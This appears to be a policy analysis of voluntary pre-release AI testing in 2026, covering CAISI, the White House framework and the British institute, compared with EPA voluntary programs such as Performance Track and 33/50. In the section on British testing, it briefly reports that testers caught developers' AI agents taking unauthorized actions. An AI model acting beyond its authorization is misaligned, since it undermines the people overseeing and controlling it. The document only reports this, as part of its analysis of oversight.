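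Critics quoted by the AP fear that politics will influence the center's decisions, and that officials could change or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The critics are mostly worried on the public's behalf. A developer has less to fear from a center that goes easy on the whole industry than from one that goes easy on its rivals, or that passes its weaknesses to officials with whom it is already in a dispute. Anthropic was still sharing models with other parts of the government while in such a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models.

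In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the center's ability to share findings with the public was in doubt, and by August members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped. When results aren't published, a developer runs less risk of public embarrassment, but the testing is also a weaker credential, since few customers will be impressed by a test whose results they can't read.

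Companies that the government has not briefed can't estimate how much of a burden joining would be. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry in the industry that such firms might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had a different objection. He thought that secret, voluntary rules were no way to regulate such an important technology, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Both would like to see the rules, though they would probably disagree about what the rules should be.

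### When a rival does not wait

A frontier developer's costs also depend on what its competitors do. Customers who can't get one company's new model this month may buy from another, and some won't come back. The discussion so far has left this out by considering only the firm and the government. Singh and colleagues make the same simplification, assuming that one company's outcome does not depend on what the others do.

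In another example with invented numbers, two firms like the one in the badge example are offered only deep testing. If both join, they wait equally long and each nets $10 million, as before. If only one joins, it loses a further $20 million in sales. Its rival gains $5 million of that, and the rest goes to other companies or stays unspent.

| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A joins** | A gains $10m, B gains $10m | A loses $10m, B gains $5m |
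| **Firm A stays out** | A gains $5m, B loses $10m | Neither gains or loses |

A should join if it expects B to join, since $10 million is more than $5 million, and stay out if it expects B to stay out. Both joining and both staying out are therefore stable, and the firms may remain outside, the worse outcome, because neither trusts the other to join. A government can help just by getting them to commit at the same time.

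The problem is worse if the rival captures the whole $20 million. If B joins, A then gains $20 million by staying out but only $10 million by joining. A also does better by staying out if B stays out. Both firms therefore stay out and gain nothing, although each would have gained $10 million if both had joined. A joint announcement won't solve this, because each firm would want to break its word. The program would have to offer an extra reward of more than $10 million for joining, or make testing compulsory.

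Which table is more accurate depends on how many customers switch, which outsiders can't see. Companies seem to join in groups. CAISI announced three agreements on one day in May. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the new framework. This pattern fits the first table, but governments like to announce several signatories at once anyway.

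The summer's restrictions also gave rivals a chance to win customers. OpenAI was free to pursue Anthropic's customers for most of June, and Anthropic had Fable 5 back on the market more than a week before OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 to everyone.

### Developers outside the programs

An agreement among American companies does not stop a competitor that never joins from taking their business. Suppose a foreign developer takes $12 million of business from each of the two firms while they wait. Each then loses $2 million even when both join, so deep testing is not worthwhile for either firm, however much they trust each other.

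Chinese developers are the obvious source of a substitute, since they don't take part in American testing before release and so aren't delayed by it. How much American firms lose depends on how good the substitute is. A 30-day wait leaves a developer with most of a three-month lead but wipes out a two-week one. Washington could make the substitute harder to get. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have stopped Americans from using their software without a license. That would protect American developers from losing business to those companies during testing, but customers who like the Chinese models would be somewhat worse off.

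Open-weight models developed in the United States may also fall outside the White House review. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would apply only to closed models, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell. giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes the same plan to people familiar with the August meeting. Meta and Nvidia are developing open models. If the exclusion stands, their agreement to the framework placed little burden on that work.

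Open models are an awkward omission because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so testing before release is the last chance to catch a serious flaw. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 three days after launch because the model ran on computers the company controlled. The exclusion also gives closed developers reason to complain, since their open competitors can launch while they wait. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expected highly capable open models to appear by default if governments regulated lightly, and counted racing between companies among the dangers of that approach. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier development, but testing only part of the market encourages racing whether or not one supports a halt.

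### Late, narrow and refused access

Britain found out early that developers can publicly agree to testing and then accept very little of it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet let the British institute test their newest models before release, and that Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so.

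By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, by September 2025 Anthropic was saying that government researchers had access to its systems at several stages of development, which is deeper access than testing only the finished product. In April 2026, the British institute published an evaluation of a preview version of Mythos, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

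Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the company had not publicly explained why, and relays a suspicion that it was falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic may also have withdrawn because the institute's testers had caught its agents taking unauthorized actions in August. But they had caught OpenAI's agents too, and OpenAI did not withdraw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a British government spokesperson said the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

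The suspicion about Washington looked stronger three weeks later. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until after an American review. Officials reportedly wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The June order already let the US government see a model before any other trusted partner, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes.

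In 2024 the British institute had to persuade companies that testing was worth the trouble. By late 2026 it also had to wait for the US government, which a developer could offend by letting the institute test a model too early. The Cabinet Office says the institute still works closely with Anthropic, but neither side has said whether British researchers will get Mythos 5.1 later.

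## EPA's Performance Track: who joined and why

The National Environmental Performance Track can help explain why companies volunteer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran it from 2000 to 2009 and described it as its "flagship" voluntary program. Members promised to do more for the environment than the law required. In return, EPA gave them public praise, access to its officials and some small exemptions from its rules. Researchers questioned the businesses that joined and many that didn't.

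Performance Track's exemptions were a form of legal relief, which AI testing does not offer, so the comparison between the two is imperfect. But the exemptions were worth so little that the comparison is closer than it first appears.

The most thorough study, *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash 2014), brings together several years of research on who joined and why. Although EPA paid for part of that research, the study harshly criticizes the program.

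### How a facility got in

Members were individual sites, which EPA called facilities, so one company could have dozens of memberships. Any site in the country could apply, from a chemical plant to a post office. EPA pictured the sites on a bell curve, with environmental leaders at one end, lawbreakers at the other, and a large middle group that did little more than obey the law. It planned to reward the leaders and send its inspectors to the lawbreakers, and it hoped the middle group would improve to earn the same rewards.

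A facility had to meet four criteria:

- It had an environmental management system, which is a set of internal procedures for setting environmental goals, checking progress and correcting failures.
- It had a record of obeying environmental law, with no criminal conviction in the past five years and no significant civil violations in the past three.
- It could show past improvement on at least two environmental measures, and it promised future improvement on at least four. Sites with fewer than fifty employees needed half as many.
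- It told its local community about its environmental activities and responded to concerns.

Each facility chose its own goals, usually from EPA's list of categories. The agency wanted "significant" goals but never defined how ambitious they had to be. In one year's progress report, 86% of the 1,228 goals concerned waste, energy, air emissions, water or materials. Coglianese and Nash point out that improvements in these areas, except perhaps air emissions, often save a company money. One would expect facilities to choose such goals when easy and hard ones earn the same recognition.

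The application form was 29 pages long, and its instructions were more than 50. A contractor checked each form for gaps, and EPA searched its enforcement databases and consulted the Justice Department. Officials often helped applicants make corrections. Nobody visited applicants' sites before admission. EPA admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants, or 75%.

After admitting facilities, EPA made about 250 visits over the life of the program, covering less than a third of them. In 2003 it visited 24 members and found that 15 had substandard management systems, although all 24 had passed the screening on paper. EPA asked facilities with such problems to withdraw, and from 2004 it required an independent assessment of every applicant's system. Problems with the systems then declined.

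The stricter rule does not seem to have deterred applicants. EPA received 94 applications in 2003, 95 in 2004 and 115 in 2005. This isn't a clean test, because EPA also added some regulatory benefits in 2004 and recruited hard throughout. Another 56 members left voluntarily in 2004, but the founding members' terms also ended that year. Still, the figures are slight evidence that a voluntary program can demand more without losing most of its members.

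Members sent EPA a report every year and reapplied every three years. EPA could remove a member for failing to report, but not simply for missing its goals.

### What members received

EPA recognized members by issuing press releases, writing to elected officials about new members, giving awards, and letting facilities fly a Performance Track flag and print the logo on their promotional material. It also persuaded some social investment advisers to count membership when rating companies. Members could network through an annual conference, regional meetings, a mentoring scheme and sessions with senior EPA officials.

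The legal relief consisted of minor conveniences. EPA made members a low priority for routine inspections. Large producers of hazardous waste could keep it on site for two or three times the normal period. Some members could report on air pollution less often, inspect their own equipment less often, or renew a water permit faster. EPA's *Performance Track*, a web page of common questions about the program, stressed that low priority did not exempt anyone from inspection.

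Many members never received even this much, because states carry out most inspections and issue most permits. Coglianese and Nash report that fifteen states had agreed by September 2006 to make members a low priority, some with conditions. *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), a report by EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, gives a lower figure of 11 out of 57 states and territories, taken from a chart that EPA later called incomplete. The watchdog concluded that federal inspections of members had fallen but that state inspections mostly had not. EPA was partly to blame. It had asked states to go easy on members, but it also graded state agencies on how many inspections they made, so a state that complied risked a worse grade.

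EPA estimated in 2004 that special treatment would save Performance Track members about $700,000 in total over three years, through lower monitoring costs and more flexibility. Coglianese and Nash put this at about $1,350 per facility a year, though dividing the total among the roughly 300 members at the time gives closer to $800. Either figure is trivial for a site with several hundred employees, although the estimate may leave out what a manager would pay for fewer inspections.

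Members seem to have joined Performance Track more for a good relationship with regulators than for regulatory incentives. In a survey that EPA commissioned in 2006, which 76% of members answered, regulatory incentives ranked last among twelve possible reasons for joining. In a similar survey two years earlier, the most important reason was a "collaborative/amicable relationship" with EPA and state agencies. Members may have understated their interest in regulatory incentives, since it would be awkward to tell EPA that they had joined to avoid its inspectors.

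Members also told EPA they wanted the legal benefits expanded. They may have ranked legal relief last because the program offered so little of it, and might have ranked a large exemption much higher. The surveys therefore show that facilities will join a program without valuable legal relief, but not that they are indifferent to it.

### Five pairs of facilities

Members' own reasons for joining can't explain why similar businesses stayed out, so Coglianese, Nash and Jennifer Howard-Grenville compared five members with five similar facilities that had never applied. They picked the five members at random from the founding members in one region, after excluding facilities that did not have to report toxic releases and those that belonged to Johnson & Johnson, which had too many members to be typical. They then looked for a match for each one in the same narrow industry, with a similar number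 of employees, legal record and surrounding community.

The members and non-members were reasonably well matched. None of the ten facilities had broken environmental law in at least two years, and all except one non-member had reduced their toxic releases. The researchers interviewed the environmental manager at each site, and an assistant who did not know which sites were members also coded the transcripts.

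Managers in both groups described much the same outside pressures. They treated regulation as non-negotiable, often found it irrational, and believed they got on well with their neighbors. They seldom mentioned economic pressure. The clearest differences between the groups were inside the companies.

Managers at member facilities had bosses who wanted to join or at least supported joining. At the matched facilities, managers doubted that their bosses would care much about recognition from EPA. This affected how burdensome joining seemed. Members often called it an easy decision because they already did most of what EPA asked. A manager at one matched facility said "You just can't do everything," although that facility also appeared to be eligible.

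Members also described environmental excellence as part of their identity. One wanted to live down a "tainted past" of environmental problems. The matched facilities were more matter-of-fact and saw environmental management as a way to avoid accidents, fines and interruptions to production.

Finally, members liked dealing with outsiders. They described membership as advertising, and they expected to settle any minor violation amicably with officials who already trusted them. The matched managers wanted recognition from customers and clear minimum standards from government, and they thought EPA's talk of "partnership" was misguided.

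The members' hope for amicable treatment makes it harder to separate reputation from legal relief. EPA's rules gave trusted members no right to leniency, but managers joined partly because they expected some. The $1,350 estimate probably leaves out the value of this kind of informal insurance.

### The survey

Ten interviews are too few to show how common an explanation is, so Coglianese, Nash and Jonathan Borck sent a survey to 3,346 facilities (3,947 elsewhere in the 2014 article). They included every facility that had applied to Performance Track and a random sample from four industries with many members in the program, including chemicals and electronics. They received 678 completed replies, about 180 of them from applicants.

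The table compares average answers from facilities that had applied to Performance Track with those from facilities that never had. The applicants include some that EPA rejected, which suits a study of why businesses volunteer, because they volunteered too. Answers are on five-point scales, where a higher number means more support, importance or likelihood.

| Question | Applied | Never applied | Statistically significant difference? |
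|---|---|---|---|
| Top management's support for voluntary programs | 4.6 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Benefit: recognition as a top performer | 4.19 | 3.58 | Yes |
| Benefit: better employee morale | 3.50 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Benefit: help if a compliance problem arises | 3.88 | 3.96 | No |
| Benefit: faster permits | 3.70 | 3.80 | No |
| Benefit: exemption from inspections | 3.23 | 3.22 | No |
| Cost: closer scrutiny by government | 2.55 | 3.24 | Yes |
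| Cost: information becomes available to others | 2.61 | 3.12 | Yes |
| Likelihood of stringent regulation in the future | 3.5 | 3.6 | No |

The survey responses agree well with the interviews. Applicants had more enthusiastic managers and cared more about recognition than non-applicants did. They were also more likely to sell directly to consumers, and 75% belonged to another voluntary program, compared with 31% of non-applicants. Of the six costs on the survey, the two groups differed most on closer government scrutiny.

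Both groups gave the legal benefits similar, middling scores. Facilities that had never applied rated help with a compliance problem above every other benefit, including recognition. Legal relief evidently had some appeal to the businesses that stayed out, but what EPA offered was too small or too uncertain to bring them in.

The two groups also had similar expectations of future regulation. The prospect of new rules may still have influenced both, because a survey comparing joiners with the rest can't detect an influence that affects them equally. Both groups named government agencies as the strongest influence on how they managed the environment, and those that had never applied rated that influence slightly higher (4.40 against 4.20).

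There are other reasons to be careful with these numbers. Only 33% of the applicants' sample and 21% of the random sample replied, excluding surveys that could not be delivered. Coglianese and Nash compared the respondents with what they knew of the industries and found no substantial differences, but managers who answer surveys about voluntary programs may be more inclined to volunteer than those who don't. People also tend to give flattering reasons for what they do, and these respondents rated themselves highly. Even facilities that had never applied rated their environmental performance compared with others at 4.2 out of 5, while applicants rated theirs at 4.6.

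The applicants also answered after they had applied, so membership may have caused some of the difference. A manager may come to fear EPA's scrutiny less after two years of pleasant meetings with the agency.

Of the respondents who were not members, 52% had never heard of Performance Track, and another 26% knew only a little about it. Most of them had therefore not weighed the costs and benefits of joining and decided against it. Their answers show how they felt about voluntary programs in general, so the interviews are better evidence about the actual decision whether to join.

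### Outgoing, but not necessarily the best

Coglianese and Nash conclude that Performance Track attracted "extroverts", meaning organizations that seek out regulators and community groups and value their approval. They don't mean the word as an insult. EPA had advertised members as top environmental performers, but nobody could show that they were.

EPA collected data only from facilities that applied, so it could not compare them with the ones that stayed away. In two of the three statistical models the researchers report, the applicants EPA admitted released, on average, about three million pounds less toxic material than those it didn't admit. This result disappeared when the researchers weighted the releases by their risk to health.

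Members did worse in another comparison, which ranked all facilities that report toxic releases by how poisonous their chemicals were and how many people lived nearby. Of the 129 members with suitable data, 64% were in the riskier half. This does not show that they were careless, because the ranking does not adjust for size or industry, and even a well-run chemical plant in a city will look worse than a small workshop in the country.

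The EPA Office of Inspector General compared members with their own industries, which is fairer. It drew a random sample of 40 members in 2006. Of the 35 that had been inspected, 22 had no compliance problems and did better than their industry's average on every measure, while 13 did worse on at least one. Of the 27 that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average and five released more. Four facilities did worse than average on both compliance and toxic releases.

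The watchdog established only that the majority were better than average, though it described them as showing "top performance". Being better than average means less for toxic releases, because a few very dirty plants can raise an industry's average so much that most of the others fall below it.

Of the 30 facilities in the sample that had completed a three-year cycle, only two met all the goals they had set for themselves. The others most commonly met half. Across all 40 facilities in the sample, performance on the chosen goals improved by an average of 16%, but at five it got worse.

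EPA accepted all of the watchdog's recommendations but disputed much of its reasoning. The agency's main defense was that it had told members to set ambitious "stretch" goals, so success should be judged by how much they improved. It counted the 118 goals of those thirty facilities, found that they had met half, and called this "an indication of significant success". Asking for ambitious goals was reasonable, but EPA had never defined "ambitious", so an outsider couldn't tell a facility that had narrowly missed a hard goal from one that had made little effort on an easy goal.

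EPA later quoted both critics in the program's favor. It cited the watchdog's remark about top performance and an earlier report by Coglianese and Nash, which said the program's screening seemed to separate top performers "from among all facilities that apply". Both quotations are genuine, but neither compares members with similar facilities that had never applied, which was the comparison that mattered.

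EPA also could not show that membership caused the improvements. Many members had their management systems before they applied, and some would have saved water or energy anyway because it was cheaper. EPA told the watchdog that it was careful not to give the program sole credit, and that it had anecdotes of members adding goals or strengthening their systems to qualify. Those anecdotes are some evidence that the program had an effect, but a selection effect (a difference that existed before anyone joined) could explain most of the other improvements.

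RAND, a research institute that EPA had hired shortly before the program ended, gave a kinder assessment. Hassell, Clancy and colleagues (2010), in *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, judged that the program's concepts, design and execution had "mixed success". They recommended that EPA keep experimenting with voluntary programs, but with a tighter focus and independent ways to check performance.

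The RAND team also criticized EPA for having only one level of membership. EPA had planned a more demanding tier, the Stewardship Track, but dropped it. Officials weren't sure what to require, and some worried that a higher tier would imply that the existing "top performers" weren't at the top. According to Coglianese and Nash, the team thought dropping the tier had undermined the program because EPA could not give better performers better rewards. Facilities received their benefits for joining and gained little by doing more afterward.

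### A small membership and a sudden end

The program began with 227 members and grew by about forty a year, to 547 by the time it ended. Officials mailed postcards, telephoned likely candidates and toured trade shows, and in 2004 the head of EPA wrote to the chief executives of 18 major companies asking for help. Coglianese and Nash estimate that the program enrolled less than 0.1% of the roughly 700,000 American facilities with environmental permits. Most of those facilities could not have qualified, so this comparison makes recruitment look worse than it was. But about 5,460 American facilities had management systems certified to the main international standard in 2007, and Performance Track had only about a tenth as many members.

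There were even fewer separate decisions to join than members, because five organizations accounted for 142 of the final 547 members. The US Postal Service had the most, with 37, followed by Johnson & Johnson with 36.

Over the years, 154 members left voluntarily, and EPA expelled or refused to renew another 82. The reason members most often gave for leaving was the closure, sale or reorganization of their site. Others found the reporting a burden or saw too little value in membership. EPA usually removed members for a missing annual report or a deficient management system.

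The program's opponents were mostly environmental groups. When EPA proposed expanding the legal benefits in 2005, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council wrote a letter objecting, and about thirty other organizations soon supported him. They argued that members had not performed well enough to deserve looser oversight, and EPA ended up adding very little. Members ranked legal relief last among their reasons for joining, yet it did much to turn outsiders against the program. The dispute also illustrates what Coglianese and Nash call the participation paradox, in which larger rewards lead to stricter entry rules and therefore fewer members.

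NBC ran critical coverage of Performance Track in April 2008, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* did the same that December. In the *Inquirer*, Lisa Jackson, soon to be President Obama's choice to run EPA, dismissed the program as "window-dressing". She announced its end on 16 March 2009, two months after taking office, and it closed on 14 May. Members could keep displaying their certificates but had to stop calling themselves members, and they lost their low priority for inspections and their longer storage times. Some of them later formed a private group, the Stewardship Action Council, to continue setting goals and sharing advice. It had more than a hundred members by the time Coglianese and Nash wrote, so some organizations apparently valued these activities even without EPA's exemptions.

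### What carries over to AI developers

Performance Track shows that organizations will volunteer for government oversight when the legal relief is close to worthless, but it is much weaker evidence that they will accept oversight that could harm their business. Most members joined because they already did what EPA wanted, so membership meant a long form and an annual report. Nothing EPA asked of them could stop a factory from shipping its products, whereas deep testing of an AI model may delay its launch.

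As with Performance Track membership, a developer's agreement with CAISI is some evidence that it is willing to deal with government, but very little evidence that its models are safer than a rival's. CAISI is better placed to check than EPA was, because it examines the models themselves, while EPA mostly examined paperwork. It can also test open-weight models from companies that never signed an agreement, so it can compare its partners with at least some outsiders.

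Performance Track members' wish for a friendly relationship with their regulator is harder to apply to AI developers. EPA could inspect and fine members, so they had reason to want its goodwill. CAISI can't inspect or fine developers, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models, so a developer may reasonably want good relations there. An election can quickly change the value of those relations, as Performance Track's members learned in 2009.

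The finding about extroverts is the least useful of the main results for AI. It describes average differences across hundreds of facilities, most of which could ignore EPA's invitation without anyone noticing. A large AI developer can't do that, as the pressure on Meta showed. OpenAI and Anthropic may have signed first because they are more extroverted than other developers, or because they were among the companies with the most to gain or lose from Washington's opinion of them. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

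A company's attitude to government scrutiny may still affect how much testing it accepts after it signs. Among American factories, those most worried about scrutiny tended not to apply to Performance Track. A large AI developer with the same worry is more likely to be noticed if it stays out, so it may sign and then offer late access, a short visit or a model with its safeguards still on. This may partly explain why Britain's AI Safety Institute struggled to get early access to new models in 2024.

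## What other voluntary environmental programs show about membership and results

Nine years before Performance Track, EPA started its first voluntary pollution program, called 33/50. The agency asked companies to release less of seventeen toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, and offered no exemption from any rule in return. Nearly 1,300 companies joined. Under Project XL, which started in 1995, EPA would consider waiving almost any environmental rule for a company that could show it would get better environmental results without that rule, but only about fifty took part.

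Coglianese and Nash attribute the difference to what each program required of applicants. To join 33/50, a company wrote EPA a letter promising to reduce its releases of at least one of the chemicals by any amount. The program was named for its national targets, cuts of 33% by the end of 1992 and 50% by 1995 from 1988 levels, but individual companies did not have to adopt them. EPA sent back a certificate signed by its administrator and did not try to check whether each company kept its promise.

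An applicant to Project XL had to show, among other things, that its plan would improve environmental performance, reduce costs and paperwork, and involve outside groups. The applicant then negotiated an agreement with regulators and community groups, which EPA could reject even after everyone else had accepted it. If EPA approved the agreement, the agency still had to issue a formal rule for that one site and invite public comment. Intel's agreement took 100 meetings of four to six hours each.

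EPA invited 10,167 companies to join 33/50 and 1,294 accepted, according to Innes and Sam (2008) in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. Only about one in eight joined, but those companies produced 59% of the releases of the seventeen chemicals in 1990. An early study of the program's membership by Seema Arora and Timothy Cason (1996) found that large companies were more likely to join. A count of members can therefore make a program look smaller than it is. The five companies in AI testing are likewise a tiny share of the firms that train models, but they account for many of the most capable models.

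### The participation paradox

Coglianese and Nash think the contrast between the two programs is another case of the participation paradox. It begins when an agency offers a valuable reward, such as an exemption from a rule. Environmental groups and members of Congress then watch who gets it, because a polluter with a government seal of approval could cause a scandal. Officials protect themselves by making the program harder to enter. The extra forms, meetings and checks deter more companies than the extra reward attracts, so membership falls.

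This is consistent with the participation condition, under which a firm joins if its benefit is at least as large as its cost. A larger reward still makes joining more attractive if nothing else changes. The paradox arises because officials respond to the larger reward by raising the cost of joining by more than the reward is worth to most companies.

They do so partly because the two sides value exemptions differently. Even a small exemption was a serious concession for EPA, because it gave up some legal authority and risked a political fight. The same exemption might save a factory manager a few inspections of a waste tank. EPA therefore wanted a lot in return for exemptions that factories didn't value much.

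### Twenty-nine programs and three states

Coglianese and Nash looked for the same pattern in 29 EPA partnership programs running in late 2005, including Performance Track. They and a research assistant separately rated each program from 1 to 3 on how hard it was to enter and how much it offered. Programs scored 2 for benefits if they offered only public recognition and 3 if they offered some regulatory relief.

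None of the programs easiest to enter offered the highest level of benefits. Programs that were harder to enter tended to have fewer members, though the trend was slight. The median program had about 34 members for each year of its existence.

The most striking difference in membership is between SunWise, which had about 13,000 members, and Sustainable Futures, which had eight, but it is very little evidence of how a chemical company weighs a legal exemption. SunWise was a program for schools. To join, a school filled in a form saying it wanted to learn about sun protection, and EPA sent it a packet of information. Sustainable Futures required days of training and asked product engineers to change how they worked, in return for faster treatment under the law on toxic chemicals.

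The state programs allow a fairer comparison because some states run several levels of membership at once, under the same agency and with the same pool of local businesses.

| State | Members at the easiest level | Members at the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina (2011) | 97 | Just over a dozen |
| Virginia (fiscal year 2012) | 150 | 38 |
| Wisconsin | 82 | 6 |

These figures are consistent with the paradox, but most tiered programs would be expected to have fewer members at the top. North Carolina's highest level required a mature environmental management system, which many businesses lacked. The additional reward was also modest, consisting of recognition from the head of the state agency and a place in two advisory groups. The state's figures are therefore weak evidence of what a large exemption would do.

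### How well the explanation holds up

Coglianese and Nash admit that their ratings are imprecise and that 29 programs are too few to control for other differences. Some programs had far more potential members than others. EPA promoted some more heavily, and companies may have joined some because they feared new rules or lawsuits. The programs also counted members differently, with 33/50 counting companies and Performance Track counting individual sites.

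A program's age also affects its membership. The Voluntary Protection Programs, a workplace safety scheme on which EPA modeled Performance Track, had only 71 member sites after nine years, the age at which Performance Track closed. By the time Coglianese and Nash wrote, the scheme was over thirty years old and had about 2,300, more than four times Performance Track's final total.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Coglianese and Nash acknowledge that an agency might decide on strict entry rules first and then add rewards to make up for them. They have fairly good evidence that demanding programs stay small, but weaker evidence that larger rewards make programs demanding. The best example of rewards having this effect is the 2005 dispute over Performance Track's benefits, in which environmental groups called for stricter entry rules.

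AI testing has so far avoided this kind of dispute, perhaps because developers receive no exemption for outsiders to object to. If Congress offered protection from lawsuits in return for testing, critics would probably demand tests that are hard to pass. That might be good, since strict entry is one way to get deep testing. But a government that lost even one frontier developer might miss the year's most dangerous model, while EPA could lose a hundred factories from a voluntary program without much harm to the environment.

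### Unofficial rewards in 33/50

The contrast between 33/50 and Project XL also depends on whether 33/50 offered no relief in practice. EPA described it as "enforcement neutral", meaning members would get no leniency and companies that declined to join would get no extra scrutiny. Innes and Sam suspected that inspectors went easier on members anyway, and tested this with records from 1989 to 1995 on about 320 publicly traded manufacturers and their 1,257 facilities.

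A company that had faced a Clean Air Act enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join than a similar company that hadn't. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995, membership had reduced inspections of a company's facilities by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%.

These estimates need some caution. Before any adjustment, the average number of inspections rose by the same amount at members' and non-members' facilities. The advantage appears only after Innes and Sam adjust for other differences, such as members being much larger at a time when inspectors were paying more attention to large companies. A fall in enforcement actions could also mean members were breaking fewer rules. Innes and Sam adjusted for past violations and pollution, but they couldn't observe everything an inspector would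 notice.

Still, their results fit what managers at Performance Track facilities told interviewers, which was that they wanted officials to trust them. A company can hope for officials' goodwill even when a program promises no legal relief, and a company with a poor record needs that goodwill most. If some companies joined 33/50 for that reason, a program's written terms don't fully show what its members expected to get.

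### Did 33/50 reduce pollution?

EPA considered 33/50 a success because national releases and transfers of the seventeen chemicals had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. The figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database that companies had to report to by law. 33/50 was unusually easy to study because non-members reported too and researchers didn't have to rely on members' voluntary disclosures.

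The halving overstates what the program achieved. EPA measured progress from 1988 but did not start the program until 1991. A company that released 100 tons in 1988 and 65 tons in 1990 had met the first target before the program existed. Two of the seventeen chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already phasing them out. Between 1990 and 1996, companies' releases of other chemicals in the database, which 33/50 did not cover, fell by 25%.

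Comparing members with non-members deals with some of these problems. Members' releases fell by 59% between 1990 and 1996, while non-members' fell by 43%. But a selection effect may explain part of that gap. A company that had already ordered equipment to halve its solvent emissions could join by writing to EPA, receive a certificate and look like one of the program's successes, although it would have made the same cut without joining.

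Economists try to correct for this by first estimating how likely each company was to join, based on traits such as its size, industry and legal record. They then use that estimate when they compare pollution, to allow for differences between members and non-members that the data don't record. The correction is more reliable if it uses a factor that affected whether a company joined but did not otherwise affect how much it polluted, and such factors are hard to find.

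Five studies show how far apart the answers are. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, examined the chemical industry. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) looked at individual plants, and Innes and Sam at companies across manufacturing. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, used a list of which facilities had made pledges of their own, as did Bi and Khanna (2012) in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*. (Neha Khanna worked with Vidovic, and Madhu Khanna with Damon and Bi.)

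| Study | What counted as a member | Estimated effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies that joined | A reduction of less than 19%, as Innes and Sam report it |
| Gamper-Rabindran | Every plant of a company that joined | No reduction |
| Innes and Sam | Manufacturing companies that joined | A reduction of over 45% from members' 1990 level |
| Vidovic and Khanna | Facilities with their own pledge, compared with others at member companies | No significant effect in most versions |
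| Bi and Khanna | Facilities with their own pledge | Significantly faster reductions than at non-members |

### Why the studies disagree

Pollution was generally falling in the early 1990s, so a study that doesn't account for this trend will overstate the program's effect. In an earlier paper (2007), Vidovic and Khanna found that the apparent benefit of 33/50 disappeared once they accounted for the trend. But the trend can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because Innes and Sam also accounted for it and still found a large effect.

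The studies also use different definitions of membership. EPA counted a whole company as a member even if only one of its factories took part. Treating all its factories as members mixes those that tried to cut pollution with those that did nothing, which makes the program look less effective. Bi and Khanna found a clear effect when they used each factory's own membership status and a weaker one when they used the company's.

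Vidovic and Khanna used the same kind of data to ask a narrower question. Among 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined 33/50, they compared the 126 that had made their own pledge with the 1,908 that hadn't. Any good publicity went to the parent company, so a facility gained nothing extra from its own pledge. Releases fell by 46% at the facilities with pledges and by 43% at the others. This is a sensible test of whether a promise without a reward changes anything, but it could miss much of what the program did. If a company kept its promise by cutting releases at a factory that had made no pledge to EPA, those cuts would be counted in the group without pledges.

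Their estimates are also very imprecise. In the first version of their model, facilities with pledges released an estimated 43% less than they otherwise would have, but the margin of error runs from 75% less to 29% more, so the program may have had no effect or a large one. In another version, which accounts for government inspections, the reduction was statistically significant. Vidovic and Khanna conclude that "in all cases" participation was not associated with a decline, a stronger claim than their table supports.

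They checked their answer on a larger group of 8,583 facilities, this time ignoring whether the parent company had joined, and again found no significant effect. When they copied the method of an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's paper, they found weak evidence that members had increased their releases. Two teams therefore got opposite results using much the same method on records of the same program.

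The 45% estimate from Innes and Sam has a different problem. In their data, releases fell by an average of 50% at member companies and 34% at the others between 1991 and 1995. If the program caused most of the members' reduction, without it they would have cut much less than the companies that never joined. That is possible, since companies in trouble with regulators were more likely to join, but the size of the estimate then depends heavily on the statistical correction. Innes and Sam also found that 70% to 85% of the effect came in the first year. Some companies may have found cheap reductions quickly, or they may have planned the reductions before they joined.

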